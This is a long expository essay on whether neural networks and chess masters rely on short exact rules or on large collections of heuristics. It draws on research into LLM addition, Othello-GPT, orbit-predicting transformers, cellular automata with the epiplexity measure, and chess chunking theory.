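When numbers are too long for one token, a model adding them has to carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs the carry into each column before it has written the columns to the right. The paper defines a column's "carry potential" as the sum of the column totals to its right, with the nearest divided by 10, the next by 100 and so on. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens total 14 and the units total 11, so the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and its whole part, 1, is the carry.

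The model's internal state varied smoothly with this potential. Errors were mostly off by one and clustered where the potential was close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues attribute them to noise, which could push an estimate of 0.98 past 1. If they are right, one short formula gives the carry for every column, and the errors come from the model applying it imprecisely rather than from exceptions in the task or missing rules.

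A model does not necessarily compute digits in the order it writes them. Gemma4-12B also writes one digit at a time, but Juan and colleagues found that it represents the second digit of a two-digit answer before writing the first. When they swapped this representation between answers with the same first digit, the first digit stayed the same and the second changed to match the swapped number in 77.6% of cases.

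Comparing quantities is a clearer example of models using heuristics where a short exact rule exists. To decide whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m, one can convert both to the same unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* that models become much less accurate when the two quantities are close. For close pairs of lengths, which number is larger and which unit is larger together accounted for 76% of the variation in how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one length to the other. The true difference accounted for only 2%, partly because it varies little among such pairs. These heuristics are about as short as the exact rule, so a model's use of heuristics doesn't imply that its solution is long.

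A bag of heuristics would be much longer if it needed separate rules for each way of posing a problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared sums in symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama models, and found that arithmetic in all three formats depended on a common set of neurons. In Llama-3-8B, most of the labels on the common addition neurons concerned the answer: 808 for digit patterns, 596 for remainders and 387 for ranges. Some neurons had several labels. A residue code could use these features, but the counts do not show whether the neurons form one.

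When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of these common neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. The copied activity came from a run on the same numbers, so it probably already contained much of the answer. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for a common final stage than for where the failed runs went wrong.

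### Writing out the working

If a model writes out its working, each digit and carry becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token, so it can follow the school method one column at a time. A model that answers in one step has to do the whole calculation in a fixed number of layers, which limits the algorithms it can use.

Training also affects whether a model learns to carry. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small model trained to multiply four-digit numbers developed an explicit representation of the carry when spaces separated the digits. The paper attributes the lack of a systematic carry in large models to training data that never forced them to learn one.

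Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested how accuracy falls with length when models write out intermediate steps. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts covering eight tasks, including addition and multiplication. Their theory assumes that small errors grow in proportion to the length c of the problem, and that the answer is wrong once their combined size passes a threshold. The resulting curve has only two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r and the number q of independent directions in which errors can occur. For q = 2, it reduces to

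accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 0.0001, for example, accuracy would be 98% at 50 digits, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200.

The curve fitted nearly all the results, as one would expect if a model applied the same procedure at every length with some noise, but a good fit cannot show what that procedure is. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. When they rewrote the prompt to prescribe a digit-by-digit algorithm and left out the word "addition", its accuracy followed the curve.

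For multiplication, Raju and Netrapalli had Flash write each number as a polynomial, with a power of x marking each digit's place. This made Flash more accurate than Pro was with an ordinary prompt. They also point out that models can easily write code for all these tasks. A model that can run code needs only a one-line program to add two numbers exactly.

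## Othello moves and planetary orbits

Board games and simulated solar systems make cleaner tests than the arithmetic inside language models, because researchers can generate as much data as they like from a short, exact law and train a network on nothing else. In a well-known example of each, the network predicted almost perfectly, but the researchers who examined it concluded that it had learned a collection of local rules instead of the law.

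### From a list of moves to a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal if the square is empty and the new disc traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and a game has at most 60 moves. A program of under a thousand characters, or 8,000 bits, can replay any game and list the legal moves.

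Othello-GPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters and eight layers, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It receives only the squares played so far, as bare symbols, and predicts the next one. Its input doesn't describe the board or indicate that discs change colour. Because the moves are random, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

The network keeps track of the board. Researchers found this with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activity fitted to predict some fact. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right more than 99% of the time from layer 4 onwards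 (layers are numbered 0 to 7). When researchers edited this internal board, the predicted moves changed to fit the edited position. Othello-GPT therefore works out the board and then uses it to find the legal moves, but either stage could still be a long list of rules.

### The rules inside Othello-GPT

jylin04 (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, described what both stages look like inside. (The name is the forum alias of Jennifer Lin, who worked with three colleagues.) One rule from the board stage applies when the opponent has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network's estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because the move may have trapped B4 and C4 against an opposing disc on D4. But A4 may have been legal only because of a vertical line. B4 and C4 can then still belong to the player about to move, and the rule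 pushes them the wrong way. Later layers correct the mistake. The team also saw the estimates for many squares rise and fall from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network were adding up many unreliable rules.

For the legal-move stage, the team listed 1,036 board patterns that make a move legal, each a line of opposing discs with one of the player's own at the end. There are 15 to 18 patterns for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. The team then looked for neurons that fire exactly when at least one of a group of patterns is present. They scored each neuron by F1, which reaches 1 only when there are no misses or false alarms. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns at that threshold and 90.6% at a threshold of 0.9.

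Ablating these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move that their patterns make legal by 1.5% on average, and changed the probability of other squares by only 0.03%. The effect is specific but small, so the network doesn't depend much on any one neuron. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability of the move by 15%. The team suggested that this layer lowers the probability of some moves because the network has to give all legal moves equal probability.

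Their best guess was that Othello-GPT is a bag of independent heuristics, although they could not rule out a short algorithm running alongside them. They thought the heuristics could explain why the network's top prediction is illegal about 0.01% of the time, an error that a simple program would never make. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used a stricter measure, the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves. This probability rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

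Singh and colleagues, who included two members of the original team, tried to write the rules down automatically. They fitted each neuron with a small decision tree, a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced neurons fitted this closely with their trees, but much worse when they removed those neurons. The other neurons in the layer may follow longer rules, or no rules about single squares.

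Three nested loops, over squares, directions and line lengths, generate all 1,036 patterns, much as one formula generates the residue code for arithmetic, so the legal-move stage looks like a short rule written out in full. The board stage is a better candidate for a true bag of heuristics, since the rule about A4 is sometimes wrong. The 1,036 patterns include 76 for the four centre squares, which are never empty, so the neurons may cover a larger share of the patterns that can arise in play than the percentages suggest.

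### What eight layers can compute

A commenter on the study suggested that Othello-GPT may have had no better option. People update the board one move at a time, using the finished board after move 20 to work out the board after move 21. A transformer processes all the moves in parallel, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If the network finishes the board after move 20 in layer 5, it can compute the next board in layer 6 at the earliest, and the one after that in layer 7, the last layer. It therefore has to work out each board from incomplete information about earlier boards, for example by using rules that are probably right.

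The same reader doubted that a general rule for legal moves would save space. A program can apply one copy of the rule to each square in a loop, but the network has to check every square in a single pass, so even a general pattern detector would need a copy for each square. Listing the full conditions for each square may take no more space. Another commenter, who had also looked for the best algorithm within this architecture, agreed that a bag of heuristics seemed very reasonable.

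A model with limited depth can sometimes still use an exact method. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can reproduce any machine with a finite number of states using far fewer layers than the machine takes steps. For example, suppose each of 64 signals either flips a light switch or leaves it alone. One can work out whether the light ends up on in six rounds, by combining the signals in pairs, then combining those pairs, and so on. Othello moves are much harder to combine, because the effect of two moves depends on the board they start from, and there are 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, ways to fill 64 squares with black, white and empty. There may be no compact way to combine them.

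*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of fixed depth can keep track of something like a chess position over arbitrarily long sequences. Othello games last at most 60 moves, so this result leaves open whether eight layers are enough for an exact solution of reasonable size.

The length of a task's shortest description can depend on the system that runs it. Changing the programming language alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant if both languages are general-purpose, but this bound doesn't apply to an eight-layer transformer, which is not a general-purpose computer. It cannot run a loop 60 times, so the shortest solution that fits into it may be far longer than the 8,000-bit program.

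In a general-purpose language, by contrast, even the best possible eight-layer network has a short description. A program could contain the rules of Othello, try every setting of the network's parameters at some fixed precision, and print the first one that makes the fewest errors. This program would be short but far too slow to run in practice, and the network it printed might still contain thousands of separate detectors.

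If depth is the obstacle, a network that feeds its finished state into the next step should do better. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) tested this by having networks report the final order of five objects after a sequence of swaps. On sequences eight times longer than those in training, an ordinary eight-layer transformer got under 1% right, while an eight-layer network with this feedback got 97%. When the feedback came only once every four steps, accuracy on sequences of length 64 fell from 100% to 20%.

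Feedback has not helped in the same way on Othello. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the game, including two older recurrent designs that pass their state from each move to the next. The recurrent networks' top predictions were legal 99.2% and 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the transformer. Both could have updated the board one move at a time, but they either did not learn to or did so imprecisely, so the architecture cannot fully explain the errors.

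### Orbits without Newton's law

The main experiment by Vafa and colleagues concerned planets. Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived this from a law of force,

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as how strongly the sun pulls on the planet.

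Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position of each body. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own symbol. The transformer's average squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further on a new task) to predict the forces on the planets of our solar system. They gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its outputs. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),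 does not include distance.

As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar examples, and symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law for all five samples. The examples therefore contained enough information to recover the law, given the right variables. They concluded that the network had learned heuristics that differ from one sample to another.

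Two replies appeared in February 2026. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to encoding coordinates as separate symbols, one for each interval. Neighbouring intervals start with unrelated embeddings, so the network has to learn from data that they are neighbours. In the published network, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its embedding captured only 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network that represents positions this inaccurately can hardly compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

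The researchers trained new transformers on numerical coordinates, with some noise added to keep errors from building up. The result depended on how many past positions the network could use. With 100, a linear probe could read off the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 (1 is perfect) and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and velocity. The networks with the longer history predicted better, probably because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise.

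Fitting an ellipse to a planet's orbit and following it is also a compact algorithm, so a network that hasn't learned Newton's law need not be using "a bag of heuristics". This algorithm is exact for the data of Vafa and colleagues, because they left out the planets' pull on one another and computed each path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Their network could therefore make perfect predictions without calculating forces. A simulation in which planets noticeably disturb each other's orbits would be a fairer test, since ellipses alone would then fail.

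In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning destroyed what it was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear probe to it. On systems outside the training range, the forces predicted by the probe correlated at 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning and 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions. Symbolic regression on the probe's output found a 1/r² term plus a remainder. The fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, and fine-tuning weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance.

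Their result shows that the original test was too strict, but not that the network uses Newton's law. The probe was still off by about 25% on average. Liu and colleagues could also read forces fairly easily from the networks that represented ellipses best, so being able to read forces from a network is weak evidence about which method it uses.

Later work suggests that ordinary training leaves some of the available structure unused. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained similar transformers to predict a planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. Angular momentum depends on the planet's mass, position and velocity, and stays constant along an orbit. This extra task improved the forecasts, even though the network did not use its angular-momentum output to make them.

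### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether their Othello networks treat a board the same way whichever moves led to it. They assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. The transformer scored 0.703 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An identical transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.708.

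The earlier training helped a great deal on questions with a natural answer. The trained transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. The trained network evidently holds usable information about the board, as the probes indicated, but does not sort new examples by exact position.

The transformer seems to sort boards partly by which moves are legal. It was more likely to give two different boards the same label if they allowed the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards they got wrong often still had the right legal moves. Ignoring other differences between boards is reasonable for a network trained only to predict the next move, although those differences can matter several moves later.

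The choice of training games also matters. Cao and colleagues recount an earlier finding by Vafa and others that a network trained on championship games, unlike one trained on random games, may predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small share of the championship-trained network's moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. Strong players reach only a small share of possible positions, so rules that fit their games can fail in other positions.

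Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which gives a transformer no built-in reason to compress the past into a compact state. They also trained the network to predict its own next internal state from the current one and the next symbol. This produced more compact representations and better results on tests of world modelling and planning. So even when a task has a short law, an ordinary network's solution may be long at least partly because of how the network was trained.

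## Cellular automata: short rules that need long predictors

Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, and many physicists expect the other basic laws of nature to be short too. This suggests an argument that natural tasks must have short solutions. A short program containing those laws could in principle simulate the world, including everything people say, write or photograph, and a program that can generate this data can also predict it.

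The argument fails for a predictor with limited time. The clearest counterexamples are cellular automata whose rules take only eight bits to write down.

### Eight-bit laws

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step, all the cells update at once, and a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight next values, one for each pattern, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each rule's number is its list read as a binary number.

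In rule 30, the patterns 111, 110, 101 and 000 turn the middle cell into 0, and the other four turn it into 1. A single 1 then develops as follows:

```
000010000
000111000
001100100
011011110
```

The middle cell of the second row has a 1 on each side. Its pattern is 111, so it becomes 0 in the third row. The cell to its left has the pattern 011, so it stays 1.

Applying the rule repeatedly predicts any later row, but this takes time. Skipping steps requires a longer rule. After two steps, a cell depends on five of the starting cells, so a rule that jumps two steps ahead needs 32 answers, one for each pattern of those cells. A rule that jumps ten steps ahead has to cover 21 cells, so it needs about two million answers. A predictor that lacks time to compute every step therefore needs either a shortcut or an enormous table.

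Stephen Wolfram, who classified these automata, calls a process computationally irreducible if no shortcut gives the outcome much faster than running every step. Charles Bennett's related measure, logical depth, counts the steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce an object. An object is deep if it has a short description but takes many steps to produce from it.

### Separating structure from noise

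Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it cannot distinguish a shortcut from a long simulation. Finzi and colleagues therefore apply the minimum description length principle under a time limit. They consider every program P that can, within T steps, both generate samples and compute the probability of any given data. For random data X, they choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

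where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over X. The two terms at the minimum define two quantities:

- Epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the length of the best program.
- Time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the number of bits that remain unpredictable with that program.

Epiplexity is tiny for both coin tosses and a repeating pattern, although time-bounded entropy is as high as possible for the coin tosses and tiny for the pattern. Epiplexity is high only if a long program predicts the data so much better than a short one that it saves more bits than its extra length adds.

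Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes and estimated each one's description length from its training run. In one experiment, the transformers were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The results differed greatly between three rules, although each rule can be written in eight bits and takes about the same amount of computation to run.

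Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Over 48 steps the reversals cancel out, so in a ring of cells the answer is the starting row moved 48 places to the right. The transformers learned this quickly, and epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were both low. They made no progress on rule 30, where time-bounded entropy was as high as it could be and epiplexity was close to zero.

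With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as compute increased, and epiplexity was high. This rule produces gliders, small patterns that travel along the row and interact when they collide. A predictor that cannot run all 48 steps can still recognise gliders in the starting row and learn how fast they move and what each kind of collision produces. Finzi and colleagues think the transformers did this, though their evidence comes from losses and code lengths, not from the transformers' internals. If they are right, a good fast predictor for rule 54 is a long list of narrow rules, even though rule 54 itself can be written in eight bits.

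An automaton can be irreducible without needing a long predictor. Rule 30 seems to have no shortcut that a fast predictor could use, so the best fast predictor is short but useless. The catalogue for rule 54 is long because the rule has many partial shortcuts, each of which helps with some rows.

### When more compute shortens the program

In a second experiment with rule 54, transformers had to predict the row 64 steps ahead. Some predicted it directly. Others, which Finzi and colleagues call looped, first wrote out intermediate rows, and this gave them enough compute to make the prediction without the catalogue.

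At low compute, the direct transformers gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose with more compute. Above a certain budget, the looped transformers did better, and total description length and epiplexity both dropped abruptly, probably because the looped transformers had learned the short step-by-step rule.

This happened only when the transformers wrote out every fourth row. Over four steps, a cell depends on at most nine cells, including itself, which gives 512 possible patterns. Over eight steps there are 131,072 patterns, and transformers that wrote out every eighth row did no better than direct prediction.

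The researchers helped the looped transformers a great deal by training them on the correct intermediate rows. Natural data rarely include such steps. A text contains its author's words, but not the events in the author's brain that produced them. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon, and think that more compute will usually reveal more structure in natural data.

### Inferring what the generator chose

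A predictor may also need skills that the generator never uses. Finzi and colleagues take an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to infer it from the clues.

They built a simple version with rule 30. The generator ran the rule for four steps on 32 cells, then deleted up to five cells from the starting row. The transformer received the remaining cells and predicted the final row one cell at a time. With h cells missing, even a perfect predictor has a loss of h bits per row, because the visible cells give no information about the missing ones. Once the predictor has seen enough of the final row, it can work out the missing cells and predict the rest.

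The transformers reached this limit. The compute they needed grew exponentially with h, as it would if they tried all 2ʰ possibilities and discarded those that did not fit. Epiplexity also grew with h, although deleting some cells added only one trivial instruction to the generator.

In an easier version, the generator used a table of probabilities to produce a sequence of 512 symbols, choosing each from eight possible symbols according to the one before it. If the transformer saw the whole table, it could read off the probabilities, and if it saw none of it, it could estimate them by counting which symbols followed which. With part of the table missing, it had to read some probabilities and estimate the rest by counting, which the generator never does. Epiplexity was higher in this case than when the transformer saw all or none of the table.

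The order of the data can have a similar effect. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on records of chess games, with either the moves before the final board or the board before the moves. Working out the board from the moves is mechanical, but inferring the moves from the board is hard. With enough compute, both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were higher when the board came first. After further training, the board-first transformer was about as good at chess puzzles as the moves-first one and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. The order would make no difference to a predictor with unlimited time, since both records contain the same information.

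Mathematics may be another example. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (2026), a blog post about the work, points out that a short program can generate every theorem provable in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The program goes through all possible texts and keeps those that Lean accepts. A model with limited time would probably have to be longer, because it would need to store arguments and structures that recur across many proofs.

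### Short rules that leave nothing to learn

One-way functions are the limiting case. They are easy to compute, but no feasible program can find an input that produces a given output, except with negligible probability. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of cryptography depends on them. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate.

Rule 30 may be easy to run forward but hard to reverse. When Finzi and colleagues ran it for eight steps, a transformer learned to predict the final row perfectly from the starting row, but it could not predict the starting row from the final row as well as the information in the final row allowed.

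*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) considers one-way functions that rearrange the strings of n bits, so each output comes from exactly one input. The output therefore determines every bit of the input. But no program whose running time grows only as a power of n can predict from the output, noticeably better than chance, whether a randomly chosen set of the input's bits contains an odd number of 1s.

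One-way functions make it possible to build pseudorandom generators. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for a generator that stretches its seed to n bits and predictors limited in the same way,

H(G) ≥ n − 2 − nε and S(G) ≤ c + nε,

where G is the generator's output, c is a constant and ε is the tiny advantage that such a predictor could have in telling G from random bits. If the generator turns 256 bits into a million, someone with unlimited time faces only 256 bits of uncertainty, but a feasible predictor faces almost a million. The best feasible predictor is about as short as one for coin tosses, and no better.

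Pseudorandom generators are therefore not an example of a long predictor. Finzi and colleagues also proved that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows without limit as the data get larger, but the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic. For a billion bits of data, the base-2 logarithm is about 30, so even with a generous constant the guaranteed epiplexity is far less than the size of a language model.

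The data in that proof also come from a program with a secret key built in, so that program need not be short. The most important claim here is that a short, fast generator can require an arbitrarily longer predictor, which Finzi and colleagues say only seems likely.

If one-way functions exist, as cryptographers believe, there is also no efficient and reliable general test for whether a given set of data has a short, fast program. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) presents a theorem by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass about the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit. One-way functions exist exactly when every efficient method of computing this length is wrong for a non-negligible share of strings.

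### A predictor for every sequence

Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a short predictor could be very general if it had unlimited time and data. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of an endless sequence of bits and guesses the next bit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more.

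Given a predictor p, the proof constructs an infinite sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what p guesses after seeing the previous bits, so p gets every bit wrong. For example, if p first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last bit it saw, the sequence is 101010….

A program for this sequence consists of p and a short instruction to reverse its guesses. The sequence is therefore at most c bits more complex than p, where c is the same for every predictor. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity greater than n, so p must have complexity greater than n − c.

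Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. It runs all programs of up to n bits and predicts with the first one whose output matches the sequence so far. Most of its length is a single number, the count of those programs that produce endless output.

The theorem is about predictors that can learn a whole class of sequences, but a predictor for our world has to work only in our world. If time is unlimited, the argument from short laws is correct for any single sequence that a program can generate. The predictor can run that program to get the next bit, so it needs to be only slightly longer than the program.

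Legg describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose first n bits can be computed in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. To guess the next bit after the first 100, it runs all programs of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps altogether. Some sequences need a long predictor even with unlimited time, but they are practically impossible to compute. Legg's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that our world needs a long predictor, and any argument that it does must depend on limits on computing time.

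### Estimates for text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues also estimated epiplexity for web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using five billion tokens of each and up to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images, but in all three it was a tiny fraction of the total information. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

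They also used published measurements of how loss falls with model size and data to make estimates for a trillion tokens, and text again had the highest estimate. With no limit on training compute, their formula gives about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes) for text and between one and five billion bits for images made of raw pixels, depending on the resolution.

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found the same order for text and images with an improved method, and very little structure in random or repeating strings. They point out that the method behind the trillion-token figures does not produce a valid code for the model, so those figures are rough. But the improved method's code length can only grow during training, so it still counts information that the network has forgotten.

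All these numbers describe programs found by training, and a shorter program that runs just as fast might exist. Finzi and colleagues mention that a direct simulation of the laws of physics would be shorter but slower. They think it would probably take more computation than any physically possible observer could do, and that natural data should therefore count as having high epiplexity for all practical purposes.

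Some later work questions how much epiplexity reveals about learning. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes it as a static measure of the available structure, regardless of what the learner does. In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) examined a formula that others had proposed as a fast approximation to epiplexity. They constructed two representations of the same data that received identical scores, although one allowed perfect classification and the other allowed only guessing. This is a problem for training networks with the formula, but it matters less for how long the descriptions of natural tasks are, because a long description need not be useful.

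### From laws to predictors

The automata remove one reason to think that natural tasks have short solutions. They don't show that the solutions are long, because some short laws have short, fast predictors. Rule 15 has one, and so does the motion of a planet along Kepler's ellipse. We can't tell from the experiments whether language is more like these cases or more like rule 54. Losses on text keep falling as compute increases, as they did for rule 54, but they would also keep falling if text were largely a long list of unrelated facts.

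The original argument also leaves out the starting state. A simulation of the world needs the laws, the starting state and, if nature involves chance, the outcome of every chance event. It also needs directions for finding the relevant text or photograph in its output.

Finzi and colleagues illustrate the importance of the starting state with the Lorenz system, three short equations whose solutions are chaotic. They trained a language model to predict the system's state after enough time for small errors to grow about ten-trillion-fold. Giving it the starting state to ten bits of precision hardly helped. The model still learned the butterfly-shaped region where the system ends up, and roughly how often the system visits each part.

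Some features of the world may be like the butterfly, which follows from the equations and hardly depends on where the system starts. Others, such as the name of Burkina Faso's capital, depend on historical accidents. Short laws don't contain the information that settles those accidents, so even a predictor with unlimited time would need to get it from somewhere else.

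## Chess skill in people and machines

The right move in chess depends only on the rules and the position, not on historical accident. The rules fit on a page, and they determine whether a position is a win, a loss or a draw when both sides play perfectly. A short program could work this out by counting a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent, and as drawn otherwise. But it would have to follow every line of play to the end, which would take far too long from the opening position.

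A player with a few minutes per move needs a faster method, as a fast predictor did for rule 54. Strong human and machine players seem to rely on a large store of patterns.

### What masters remember

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how chess players choose a move. He found no large differences between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked, but masters spent less time on bad moves. A memory test showed a much larger difference. De Groot showed players an unfamiliar position from a master game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it (Gobet 1998, *Expert Memory*). The grandmaster in the study placed 93% of the pieces correctly, and the weakest subject, a good club player, placed about 50%.

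Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each saw a position for five seconds. When the position came from the middle of a real game and had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master lost his advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

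The master was not simply remembering whole games. In another test, he recognised four of nine positions from a puzzle book, but he recalled those about as well (83%) as the others (79%).

Chase and Simon explained the results by proposing that players store familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, in long-term memory as single units called chunks. If short-term memory has room for only about five chunks, a master whose chunks contain four or five pieces can still remember 20 or more. A chunk can also bring to mind a promising move, which would explain why de Groot's masters wasted less time on bad moves.

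### Counting the patterns

Simon and Gilmartin used a computer program to estimate the number of chunks. It identified groups of pieces through a series of tests and compared them with its stored patterns. The program recalled positions better than good club players but worse than masters. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its results that a grandmaster's recall would take between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. Later writers often quote 50,000.

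Chess has 12 kinds of piece, counting colours separately, and 64 squares, so naming a piece and its square takes about 9.6 bits. Storing 50,000 chunks of five pieces each therefore takes about 2.4 million bits, or 300 kilobytes, not counting the moves the chunks suggest. A program for the rules of chess needs only a few kilobytes.

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought 50,000 chunks was far too high an estimate. If a chunk recorded only how pieces relate to each other, it could serve for both colours and for different parts of the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, tested this by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. Swapping left and right preserves every attack and defence and, castling aside, doesn't change who should win. Recall still fell from 77% to 63% among masters and from 50% to 39% among the next strongest group.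 Swapping the two colours' sides of the board made no reliable difference. A program that stored patterns with their exact locations showed a similar drop, so Gobet and Simon concluded that 50,000 was not excessive.

The result also suggests that people store more patterns than chess requires. A player who made full use of the mirror symmetry could manage with fewer, perhaps only half as many.

The program's recall rose with the logarithm of the number of patterns it had stored, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. The list of facts that follow Zipf's law behaved the same way. Chess positions therefore seem to contain some very common local arrangements and a long tail of rare ones. But the program could learn only by storing patterns, so its results can't rule out a shorter description.

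### Templates and scrambled boards

The original theory had trouble explaining two findings. Masters still remembered a position after doing another task, which should have cleared their short-term memory, and they could recall several boards at once. *Templates in chess memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) describes a master who gradually learned to reproduce up to nine boards with over 70% accuracy, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly, which is more than seven or so small chunks can hold.

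Their revised theory adds templates. A template has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces, often typical of a particular opening, and slots that the player can quickly fill in from the current position. Gobet and Simon expect masters to have several thousand templates. Each one covers every position that differs only in its slots, so it is more like a rule with variables than an entry in a list. Some psychologists think players also use more abstract knowledge. According to the Psychonomic Society's *knowledge is still power*, David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang argue that experts recall positions better partly because they understand strategy, even when the positions share no visible pattern.

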